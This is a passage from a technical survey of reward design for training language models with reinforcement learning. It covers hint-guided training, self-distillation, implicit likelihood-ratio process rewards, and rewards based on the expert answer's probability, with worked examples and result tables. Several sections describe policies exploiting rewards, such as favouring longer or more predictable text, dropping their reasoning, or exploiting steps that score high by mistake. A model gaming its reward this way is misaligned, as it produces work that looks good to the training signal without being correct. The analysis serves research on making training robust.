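A human solution can also help the policy find its own solution. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A GRPO group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so the policy almost never learns from that problem. If a hint from the human solution raises the success rate to 1 in 10, 81% of groups contain a success. The policy still writes the whole solution itself, so it is never trained to reproduce the hint's wording.

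*QuestA* (2025) puts part of a solution in the prompt during reinforcement learning. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), the hint may be a key intermediate result, and the model gets the original question without hints at test time. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a generator to write hints from a reference solution without giving away the answer. One of its problems asks for every number base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, meaning that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A good hint would be to write 9b + 7 as a multiple of b + 7 minus a constant. The model still has to work out that b + 7 must divide 56, which gives b = 21 and b = 49.

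R³, a method in Deng and colleagues' comparison, is close to this. It starts the policy near the end of a demonstration, where success is easy, and gradually moves the starting point back. R³ averaged 26.6% on the same benchmarks, within about a point of step matching. However, it rewards correct final answers, and the hint in *Self-Hinting Language Models* also leaves the task's reward unchanged. Hints make a verifier more useful but don't replace it. Combining hints with a learned critic seems possible, though the critic would have to judge solutions that the policy could not have written on its own.

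### Letting the model teach itself from a demonstration

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of one model, without a verifier or a critic. They give the teacher the question and an expert demonstration, and prompt it to write its own response and reasoning. The student sees only the question. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's on text the student has written.

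This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implied reward. Recall that the best policy multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/β). Rearranging that formula gives the reward from the old and best policies. Nobody knows the best policy, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model that has seen the demonstration c is close to it. Dropping constants, the reward for an output y to a prompt x is

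$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

where π_k is the current student. If the student gives an unfamiliar step a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 10%, the step earns +2.3. A familiar step that falls from 20% to 5% once the model has seen the demonstration earns −1.4. A correct but improbable step can therefore earn a high reward, as long as the demonstration makes it more likely.

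On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the examples without the demonstration and all of them with it. The demonstration contained the answer, so the model could have copied it, but Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the reasoning traces and found all of them valid. They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that came without reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response length from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses only to 4,180 tokens.

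Self-distillation works only if the model can understand the demonstration. On science questions, it did worse than SFT for a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better for a 7-billion one and 7 points better for a 14-billion one. It also took about four times as long as SFT. Student models sometimes opened answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." even though they had seen no text. Shenfeld and colleagues found it hard to turn a model that doesn't reason into one that does, so a demonstration seems to steer reasoning that the model already has.

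### When the expert is wrong

Every method above treats the expert's work as good. IRL usually assumes that experts choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. Occasional mistakes therefore do little harm, but a mistake that most experts make gets a higher reward than the correct action. Suppose 60% of the doctors in a dataset prescribe antibiotics for a cold and 40% recommend rest. Under the Boltzmann-rational model from the first section, with its temperature set to 1, the inferred reward for antibiotics is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, although antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. If only 10% prescribed them, the reward for rest would be higher by 2.2.

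*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs of the same limits. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right behaviour only if the best actions are the ones real experts choose most often. In general, no method can infer both what experts want and how they go wrong from their behaviour alone. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may want the patient to recover but be mistaken about the drug, or may want a short appointment and correctly expect a prescription to achieve that.

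Supervised fine-tuning tolerates some errors. Chandra and colleagues replaced part of the correct model-written training data with completely flawed solutions. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% when half was, and 12% when three-quarters was. Learned rewards may be more fragile in some cases. If an expert's final answer is wrong, R-AIRL counts every policy trace with the correct answer as a bad example. In self-distillation, the teacher receives the faulty demonstration as input. Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations to future work.

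Schwarzer and colleagues' method, Supervised Reward Inference, uses tasks with known rewards to learn how behaviour relates to goals. One network turns a set of trajectories into a summary of the task. Another uses that summary to predict the reward in a given situation, and training minimises the prediction error. If people in the training tasks reliably overshoot a target, the networks can learn to place the reward short of where they stop. The method came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour and inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations in simulated robot tasks.

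This would help with expert error if the required data existed. For language models, a developer would need many tasks with both human work and trustworthy scores. The guarantee also requires people to behave the same way in the training tasks and the new one. Scored mathematics exams meet the data requirement, but students' mistakes in algebra are unlikely to resemble scientists' mistakes in grant proposals. Schwarzer and colleagues ran their tests on robots and in simulated worlds, not on text.

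### Strategies that a model would not sample

Some of what makes human traces improbable under the model may also make them valuable, because a policy trained only on its own attempts can't learn a strategy it never tries. *QuestA* states this formally for questions where none of the solutions the model can realistically sample are correct. On Deng and colleagues' hard problems, training with verifiable rewards didn't change the average score, while rewarding the model for matching expert steps raised it.

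However, that experiment used model-written solutions, so it shows the value of a stronger expert rather than a human one. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) used textbook-style step-by-step solutions and found that showing a model part of a solution could improve its final answer. But its models, such as a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2, were so weak that almost any competent solution would have contained something new to them.

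Mao and colleagues found that students' errors were much more varied than models' errors, which fell into a few predictable patterns. Human reasoning may therefore include approaches that models miss, although varied mistakes by students don't show that experts use varied strategies. However, Du and colleagues' model gained nothing from imitating detailed solutions by skilled people.

Imitation may be the wrong way to extract a strategy, since it copies the write-up along with the idea. A better test would be to give a policy hints on problems it never solves, using human solutions in one run and model solutions in another, and compare how many it can solve afterwards without hints. Du and colleagues have published all versions of their human solutions, and QwQ has solved the same 50 problems, so a small version of this test would take little effort to run.

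## Process rewards from likelihood ratios

Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation implies a likelihood-ratio reward, which is the log-probability that one model gives a text minus the log-probability that another model gives it. Language models compute a probability for every token, so the reward splits into one score per token without extra labelling. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proved a theorem that connects these token scores to the score of the whole text, which is the main argument for using them as process rewards.

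### From one score to many

Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a response y as

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model and π_θ starts as a copy of it. Training adjusts π_θ so that correct responses score high and incorrect ones score low. The definition comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy into r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, uses the same ratio.

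The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so r(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, each multiplied by β. Let q_t be the sum over the first t tokens. The theorem is

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over every way the reference model could finish the text, so the score of an unfinished solution is an exponential average of the rewards its possible endings would get.

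To prove it, write exp(r/β) as the probability ratio of the whole response, and split that into the ratio of the first t tokens times the ratio of the continuation c. The first factor is the same for every continuation, so it comes out of the average. The second factor averages to

$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid y_{\le t})} = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid y_{\le t}) = 1$$

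Only the likelihood ratio of the first t tokens remains, and q_t is β times its logarithm. The reward for a step is the change in q over that step, which equals β times the sum of the log-ratios of the step's tokens.

Suppose β is 1 and a solution has three steps with rewards of +0.4, +0.3 and −1.2. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and −0.5, which the sigmoid function turns into 0.60, 0.67 and 0.38. The reward model therefore estimates about a 38% chance that the finished solution is correct, and the third step causes the drop from 0.67.

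We can check the theorem after the second step. Suppose the reference model has only two ways to finish, each with probability 0.5, and one of them is the third step above. That step's reward of −1.2 means π_θ gives it a probability of 0.15, so the other step gets 0.85. The other step's reward is log(0.85/0.5), or 0.53, which brings its solution's total to 1.23. The two finished solutions have probability ratios of 0.61 and 3.42. Their average is 2.01, and the logarithm of that average is 0.70, the running total after step two.

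The ordinary average of the two final rewards is 0.37 and the higher one is 1.23, so the exponential average, 0.70, lies between them. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. For a given set of final rewards, a large β brings it close to the ordinary average and a small β brings it close to the maximum. They compare their method with Math-Shepherd, an earlier method that labels each step by sampling several completions from it. If the label is the share of completions that succeed, good steps on hard problems get low labels, because a weak model rarely solves those problems. If one success is enough for a positive label, bad steps get high labels. Math-Shepherd also needs a lot of sampling: labeling one ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions.

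The theorem's proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so the theorem holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the scores of unfinished solutions agree with those of finished ones, but any information about quality in the scores has to come from training π_θ.

### What the training needs and what it produces

Yuan and colleagues trained on about 33,000 mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each, and the researchers labelled every solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. The method therefore doesn't require step labels, but it still needs a verifier or a person to mark each solution right or wrong.

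The rewards were tested on 500 problems. Three models of different strengths wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored each solution by its worst step and chose one. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models and the three solution counts.

| How the solution was chosen | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Single attempt, no choice | 39.1 |
| Log-probability under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8 |
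| Yuan and colleagues' version of Math-Shepherd | 47.8 |
| Likelihood ratio, trained on individual verdicts | 48.4 |
| Best of six ready-made reward models | 49.1 |
| Likelihood ratio, trained on pairs with DPO | 50.4 |

The likelihood ratio trained on individual verdicts did about as well as Math-Shepherd with 38.8 times less computation. More surprisingly, choosing by the plain log-probability of a model with no reward training (second row) gave 6.7 of the 11.3 points that the best method gained. Yuan and colleagues explain that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, so it tends to give good steps high probabilities. They also found that dropping the reference model when choosing solutions reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

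π_θ learned to prefer correct solutions but did not become better at writing them. Its accuracy at solving the problems itself fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after training with DPO and to 28.6% after training on individual verdicts. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can recognise correct answers this way without being able to produce them. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to its log-ratio, but the model will still almost never write it. Razin, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time in new networks but never produced a valid route.

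AgentRM, a reward model for agents that a later section covers, also uses the likelihood-ratio formula.

### PRIME

A reward model trained only once goes out of date as the policy changes. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps training it alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, describes the procedure. The policy writes a group of solutions to each prompt, and a verifier labels them. The reward model then trains on those labels, and its log-ratios supply a reward for each token. PRIME combines the token rewards with the verifier's labels and uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each solution with the mean of the others in its group. With labels of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the outcome part of the advantage is +0.67 for the correct solutions and −0.67 for the wrong ones. PRIME does not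 divide by the standard deviation.

PRIME adds detail to the reward used in verifiable-reward training. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps by comparing PRIME with GRPO using only a verifier. The paper also compares PRIME with two of its own methods, which the next sections explain. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

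| Training | Qwen3-0.6B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama3.2-1B (%) | Llama3.2-3B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, verifier only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO, verifier and prefix values | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL, verifier and prefix values | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME scored less than a point higher than the verifier alone on the two Qwen models and less than a point lower on the two Llama models. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of test problems or from chance in training. Gao and colleagues' methods did better than PRIME on all four models, by up to 3.3 points, but researchers usually tune their own methods more carefully than the baselines.

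The log-ratios can also make training worse. When Gao and colleagues added Yuan and colleagues' reward to GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 13.3%, versus 14.5% with the verifier alone. According to the survey, summing the rewards of later steps, as the first version of R-AIRL did, also lets the policy exploit steps that get high rewards by mistake.

### Longer texts get larger scores

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, plotted the total log-ratio of 32 solutions to a single AIME problem as each got longer. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote the solutions and served as π_θ, and Qwen2.5-7B-Base was the reference. The total log-ratio rose with the number of tokens in all 32 solutions, and longer solutions tended to finish with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning tasks are usually longer than correct ones, so the total would often favour the wrong ones.

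This evidence comes from only one problem, but there is a mathematical reason to expect the same elsewhere. If π_θ wrote the text, the average log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If that average is 0.01, the total reward is about 10 for a solution of 1,000 tokens and about 30 for one of 3,000 tokens, whatever their quality. If the reference model wrote the text, the average is zero or negative, so longer solutions tend to get lower totals. If a policy starts as the reference model and moves towards π_θ, a fixed reward could therefore favour short answers at first and long ones later. Yuan and colleagues avoided adding up the whole text by scoring each solution by its worst step, but PRIME's token rewards don't have that protection.

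Yang and colleagues describe a second difficulty, caused by the term β log Z. Suppose β is 1 and every answer that the reference model gives to an easy question is correct, so the verifier scores each one 1. If every log-ratio were also 1, every answer would become 2.7 times as likely, and the probabilities would add up to 2.7 instead of 1. Log Z is 1 for this question, so the correct log-ratio is 0. According to Yang and colleagues, training a policy to match the verdicts directly, without log Z, makes it worse at writing solutions. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues' reward models became such poor solvers.

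LaSeR avoids both difficulties by using the ratio for only one token. After the model finishes a solution, LaSeR measures the probability of a special token that the model never otherwise uses. Under the reference model, this probability is about one in 10 billion for any problem. Training raises it to about two in a million after a correct solution and leaves it unchanged after a wrong one. Both probabilities are too small to affect what the model writes, and Z stays very close to 1. On 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly judged its own solutions 88.0% of the time, compared with 76.5% for a model trained with GRPO and then prompted to check its work.

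However, scoring only the last token loses the step-by-step detail that made the likelihood ratio attractive, and training still needs a verifier. The method also worked less well outside mathematics. On general reasoning questions, Yang and colleagues found that the model had limited ability to judge itself and that adding its scores to the training reward lowered performance.

### New wording

A reward model can also have a separate output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a score, as the critics in R-AIRL and GAD do. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In a small experiment, the training responses expressed agreement or disagreement with a statement, and agreement was preferred. Both kinds learned the training responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the model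 with the output layer still ranked them all correctly, while the likelihood ratio ranked about 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

This happens because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to 1, so raising one lowers others. Suppose "Yes" and "Sure" each have a probability of 40% at the start of an answer. If training raises "Yes" to 70% and "Sure" falls to 20%, then "Sure" gets a log-ratio of −0.69, even though it means the same as "Yes".

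Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the better of two responses. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Output layer (%) | Likelihood ratio (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | New examples from the same set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
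| Chat | Same set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for reasoning, because a likelihood ratio trained to recognise good mathematics in one dataset performed at about chance on mathematics in another. But the third row goes the other way, since the likelihood ratio did better when trained on chat data and tested on a different subject. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

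All these tests score whole responses, so they don't measure how well step scores carry over. A policy keeps producing new wordings of solutions during training, so dependence on wording is a serious problem for a fixed reward. Updating the reward on the policy's latest outputs, as PRIME does, should reduce this problem.

### Which step was wrong

The verdict used in training applies only to a solution's total score. In the earlier example, the steps scored +0.4, +0.3 and −1.2. A reward model that scored them −1.2, +0.3 and +0.4 would have the same total and the same training loss on this solution, but it would give the lowest score to the first step instead of the third. Gao and colleagues argue that the step scores are therefore only weakly determined and may reflect formatting or other accidental features of successful solutions.

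This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the reward model scored every possible finished solution correctly, the theorem would determine the score of every unfinished one. Training uses only a few solutions per problem, so the blame for a wrong answer can still be divided among its steps in many ways.

Gao and colleagues' correction trains the scores of unfinished solutions directly. They divide the running total by the number of tokens so far, which also counteracts the growth with length:

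$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Here π_φ is the reward model. Training pushes this score above a positive margin at every token of a correct solution and below the negative of that margin at every token of a wrong one. This also lowers the scores of any sound steps at the start of a wrong solution. But if three out of four solutions that share an opening succeed, that opening gets three pushes up for every push down. The score becomes a prediction of success from that point, called a prefix value.

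R-AIRL's dense critic also learned to predict the final outcome at every token, and training on its scores sometimes ruined the policy. One difference is that R-AIRL rewards each token with the prediction itself, while Gao and colleagues reward the change in the running total, so a sound step after a mistake doesn't have to lose reward for it again.

Gao and colleagues tested the reward models on ProcessBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds the faulty step in a solution. Its F1 score runs from 0 to 100. They compared their method with Yuan and colleagues' and with Q-RM, a strong reward model that doesn't use likelihood ratios.

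| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio trained on totals | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Prefix values | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |

Prefix values improved the score on every model, by 3.4 to 13.7 points, and roughly matched Q-RM on three of the four. The comparison is fair to the older method because Gao and colleagues scored it on each step's own tokens, which worked better than the running total that Yuan and colleagues had used. The correction helped less with choosing among finished solutions, raising average accuracy from 25.1% to 28.1% on Qwen3-0.6B but by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on the other three models. A reward model can apparently choose well between finished solutions and still be poor at finding their mistakes.

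Even after correction, a single token's score barely predicts whether the solution will succeed. Gao and colleagues took unfinished solutions, tried five possible next tokens for each, and let the policy finish. Over 2,500 continuations, the correlation between a token's reward and the success of the solution was 0.02. They expected this because one token rarely decides the outcome of a long solution and they ran only one completion per token. They treat the token reward as a local nudge towards text that the reward model scores highly, and keep the verifier's verdict in the training reward to supply information about success.

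Unlike a verdict on a whole solution, the reward model's scores cover every token the policy could have written at a given point, not just the one it chose. DistRL, the second of Gao and colleagues' methods, uses these scores to update the probabilities of likely alternatives as well as the chosen token, without sampling more solutions. It raised the accuracy of policies trained with the same reward model under GRPO by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

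A continuously updated reward model gets few examples of mistakes from easy problems, because nearly every solution is correct. In one experiment, its accuracy fell towards chance when it trained on the policy's outputs without reweighting them, and the policy ended up worse than with a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues therefore give rare outcomes more weight. If 90% of the solutions to a problem are correct, each wrong one counts nine times as much as each correct one.

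### Replacing the verdicts with expert text

All the methods so far in this section need to know which solutions are correct. A developer who has only demonstrations could instead fine-tune a model on the expert text, then use the fine-tuned model as π_θ and the original model as the reference. Text that becomes more likely after fine-tuning would earn a positive reward.

In the earlier example, experts recommend surgery for a patient 80% of the time and medication 20%. If the reference model is the untrained policy from that example and the fine-tuned model matches the experts perfectly, the rewards with β = 1 equal the ideal critic's logits at the start of training, which are 1.39 for surgery and −0.41 for medication. The likelihood ratio is therefore a way to get the critic's reward without adversarial training.

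However, if the policy trains on this reward with a KL penalty of the same strength β, the best policy is exactly the fine-tuned model, which the developer already had before any reinforcement learning. With a penalty half as strong, the best policy recommends surgery 96% of the time and medication 4%. It goes further than the experts in whatever way they differ from the reference model, so if they differ mostly in style, the policy will exaggerate the style. A critic that kept training would counteract this, but this reward stays fixed.

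In practice fine-tuning is imperfect, so reinforcement learning on the policy's own text might still help. But the reward model was fine-tuned only on expert text, so its probabilities after a mistake are extrapolations.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical basis for this approach in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for each token. They recover this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then use it to train the policy further. They report that the resulting models consistently beat the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also aims to improve on SFT by training a policy on its own outputs when demonstrations are the only data.

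Li and colleagues' result is some evidence that the reward carries information beyond SFT, but it doesn't show that a fine-tuned model can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. They tested instruction following, where a response can score better by being clearer or more complete without containing any harder inference. Shenfeld and colleagues' gains on medical questions are closer to showing this, but the demonstration there answered the same question the model was working on. A model fine-tuned on other experts' solutions has to generalise to new questions, where Razin and colleagues found likelihood ratios unreliable if the wording changed.

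*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards each of the policy's tokens with its log-probability under a second language model from a different family, using neither expert text nor a reference model. Because the two models may divide text into tokens differently, the method splits the log-probability of each of the second model's tokens among the policy's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. For example, if a token of the second model has eight characters and a log-probability of −1.6, and three of those characters belong to one of the policy's tokens and five to the next, the policy's tokens get −0.6 and −1.0.

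The evidence on plain log-probability is mixed. In Yuan and colleagues' test, it worked fairly well for choosing among several solutions to the same problem by the same model. But in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, completely flawed solutions by a larger Gemma model were more predictable to Gemma-2-2B than correct human ones. A policy trained on log-probability alone can increase its reward by writing more predictable text, including text that is predictable because it repeats itself or avoids the difficult part of the problem.

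## Rewards from the probability of the expert's answer

Several groups score the expert's text instead of the policy's, which removes the incentive to write predictable text. The policy reads a question q and writes a reasoning trace z. The training program puts the expert's answer a* after the trace and measures how probable a language model finds it there. Some versions subtract the answer's log-probability without the trace:

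$$r(z) = \log \pi(a^* \mid q, z) - \log \pi(a^* \mid q)$$

An example problem in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks for the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. The answer is 33. Suppose a model gives 33 a probability of 5% with no reasoning. A trace that completes the square and reaches 34 − c = 1 might raise this to 90%, for a reward of log(0.90/0.05), or +2.9. A trace with a sign error that reaches 16 − c = 1 might lower it to 1%, for a reward of −1.6. The reward doesn't depend on the policy's own answer, so nobody has to check it.

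The subtraction makes no difference in ordinary GRPO, because the second term is the same for every trace written for a question. It matters only if the reward has thresholds.

The likelihood-ratio rewards in the previous section compare two models on the policy's text. Here, one model scores the expert's text with and without the policy's reasoning. The length bias that Yang and colleagues found in the two-model ratio doesn't arise, because the policy can't change the length of the text that earns the reward. The closer relative is Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, which does the reverse by putting the expert's text in the prompt and scoring the policy's. Bayes' rule connects the two:

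$$\log \pi(a^* \mid q, z) = \log p(z \mid q, a^*) - \log \pi(z \mid q) + \text{const}$$

Here p(z | q, a*) is the probability that the policy wrote trace z, given that it gave the expert's answer. The constant is the same for every trace. A model that reads the demonstration in its prompt only approximates p, so the two methods can reward different traces.

### Short answers

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain probability π(a* | q, z) as the reward in a method called VeriFree. If only one string counts as correct, this probability equals the chance that the policy passes an exact-match verifier after writing the trace. If a trace leads to the right answer 90% of the time, a verifier gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.9 every time. The average reward is the same, and Zhou and colleagues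 prove that VeriFree's updates are no noisier than those from the verifier and usually less noisy.

Each update has two parts. One makes traces with above-average rewards more likely. The other is a supervised term that makes the expert's answer more likely after the trace, weighted by the answer's current probability.

They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The comparison runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model, which another group had fine-tuned to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A program graded all the models on multiple-choice questions.

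| Policy | Test | Before training (%) | Verifier model (%) | VeriFree (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did about as well as the verifier model and didn't need a second model in memory. However, a language model can usually check a six-token answer. The experiment therefore shows that VeriFree can replace a verifier, but it doesn't show that VeriFree works where no verifier could exist.

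The method is sensitive to details. The training program has to join the expert's answer to the trace at a boundary between tokens that the policy would produce, and training became unstable when Zhou and colleagues split the text in the obvious place. Removing the comparison with other traces for the same question lowered performance by more than 3 points.

VeriFree also penalises equivalent answers. If the expert wrote 8/5, a trace that leads the policy to write 1.6 gets a low reward. When Zhou and colleagues gave the method several equivalent answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy improved only slightly, so the penalty matters little for short answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) addresses the problem by measuring how likely the model is to write the expert's answer when given the policy's answer. If the model treats 1.6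 and 8/5 as equal, the score should be high.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer to add detail to a verifier's verdict. Two traces that end in wrong answers get different rewards if one makes the correct answer more likely.

### Long answers

The plain probability stops working as a reward when answers are long, because it is practically zero for every reasoning trace and the policy learns nothing. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical proofs. Before training, its average log-probability per token was −1.29, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 28%. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶ and a log-probability of −129. The log-probability can still differ by several points between traces.

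Tang and colleagues start from the quantity that SFT would maximise if it could, the log-probability of the expert's answer averaged over all traces. The average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so it gives a lower bound that a program can estimate from samples:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid q, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid q, z)\big]$$

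Suppose two traces give the expert's answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The left side, the logarithm of their average probability, is −0.69, and the right side, the average of their log probabilities, is −1.20. Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, narrows the gap by using the logarithm of a group's average probability. It rewards each trace by how much that logarithm changes when the trace joins the group. The good trace gets log(0.5/0.1), or +1.61, and the bad one gets log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59. With the simpler bound, they would get +2.20 and −2.20. JEPO penalises a bad trace less because one good trace in the group is enough to make the answer fairly likely.

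On test problems from the MATH competition dataset, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a verifier. On proofs, it beat SFT, but the measure was the likelihood of the expert's proofs, which doesn't show whether the model's own proofs were valid.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the main versions on about 50,000 proofs. Lower perplexity is better because it means the model assigns a higher probability to the expert's proof. The trace lengths include about five formatting tokens.

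| Training | Llama 3B: perplexity | Llama 3B: trace length | Qwen 3B: perplexity | Qwen 3B: trace length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.78 | 14 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.77 | 5 |

The log-probability reward matched SFT because the policy stopped reasoning. Only the supervised term still had any effect, so the method was almost the same as SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer traces went with lower probabilities for the expert's answer, which would push the policy towards shorter traces. On short-answer mathematics, the traces also shrank at first, but their length then recovered.

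Penalising short traces or drift from the original model kept the reasoning but made the results worse. A policy first fine-tuned to write the expert's answers after its own reasoning also kept its traces, but only matched SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that a model may do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, so a separate trace adds little. They also note that Tang and colleagues, who found that JEPO beat SFT, trained about ten times longer, which could explain the different result.

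### The next chapter of a book

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tried the idea on fiction. The policy reads an outline of a book, a summary of the story so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measures the perplexity (PPL) of the real next chapter y, given the story information x, with and without the plan p:

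$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) \times 100$$

If the plan lowers perplexity from 10 to 9.85, the improvement I is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above 2%. Over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, an improvement of 1% makes the real text about 500 million times as likely.

Gurung and Lapata trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 books. People who worked in creative writing compared chapters generated for four other books, making 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. The estimated chance that they would prefer the trained 7-billion-parameter policy's chapter was 90% against SFT, 76.5% against the untrained model without a plan, and 64.7% against the untrained model with its own plan. The last comparison is the fairest test of the reward, but 20 judgments are too few to rule out an even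 split. SFT was a weak baseline because the model overfitted the small dataset and its text was repetitive.

The reward tracked people's preferences to some degree, with a correlation of 0.33 across 60 comparisons. People almost always preferred the real chapters to any model's, so the reward could have missed much of what made the real chapters better.

### Content and wording

The probability of a long answer depends on how the expert phrased it as well as on what it recommends. Suppose a doctor's treatment plan has 100 tokens, and one of them names the treatment. A trace that reaches the right treatment raises that token's probability from 20% to 90%, for a reward of log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. Another trace reaches the wrong treatment but matches the doctor's formal style, which adds 0.02 to the log-probability of each of the other 99 tokens, or about 2.0 in total. The second trace gets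 the higher reward if its wrong treatment lowers the log-probability of the treatment token by less than 0.5.

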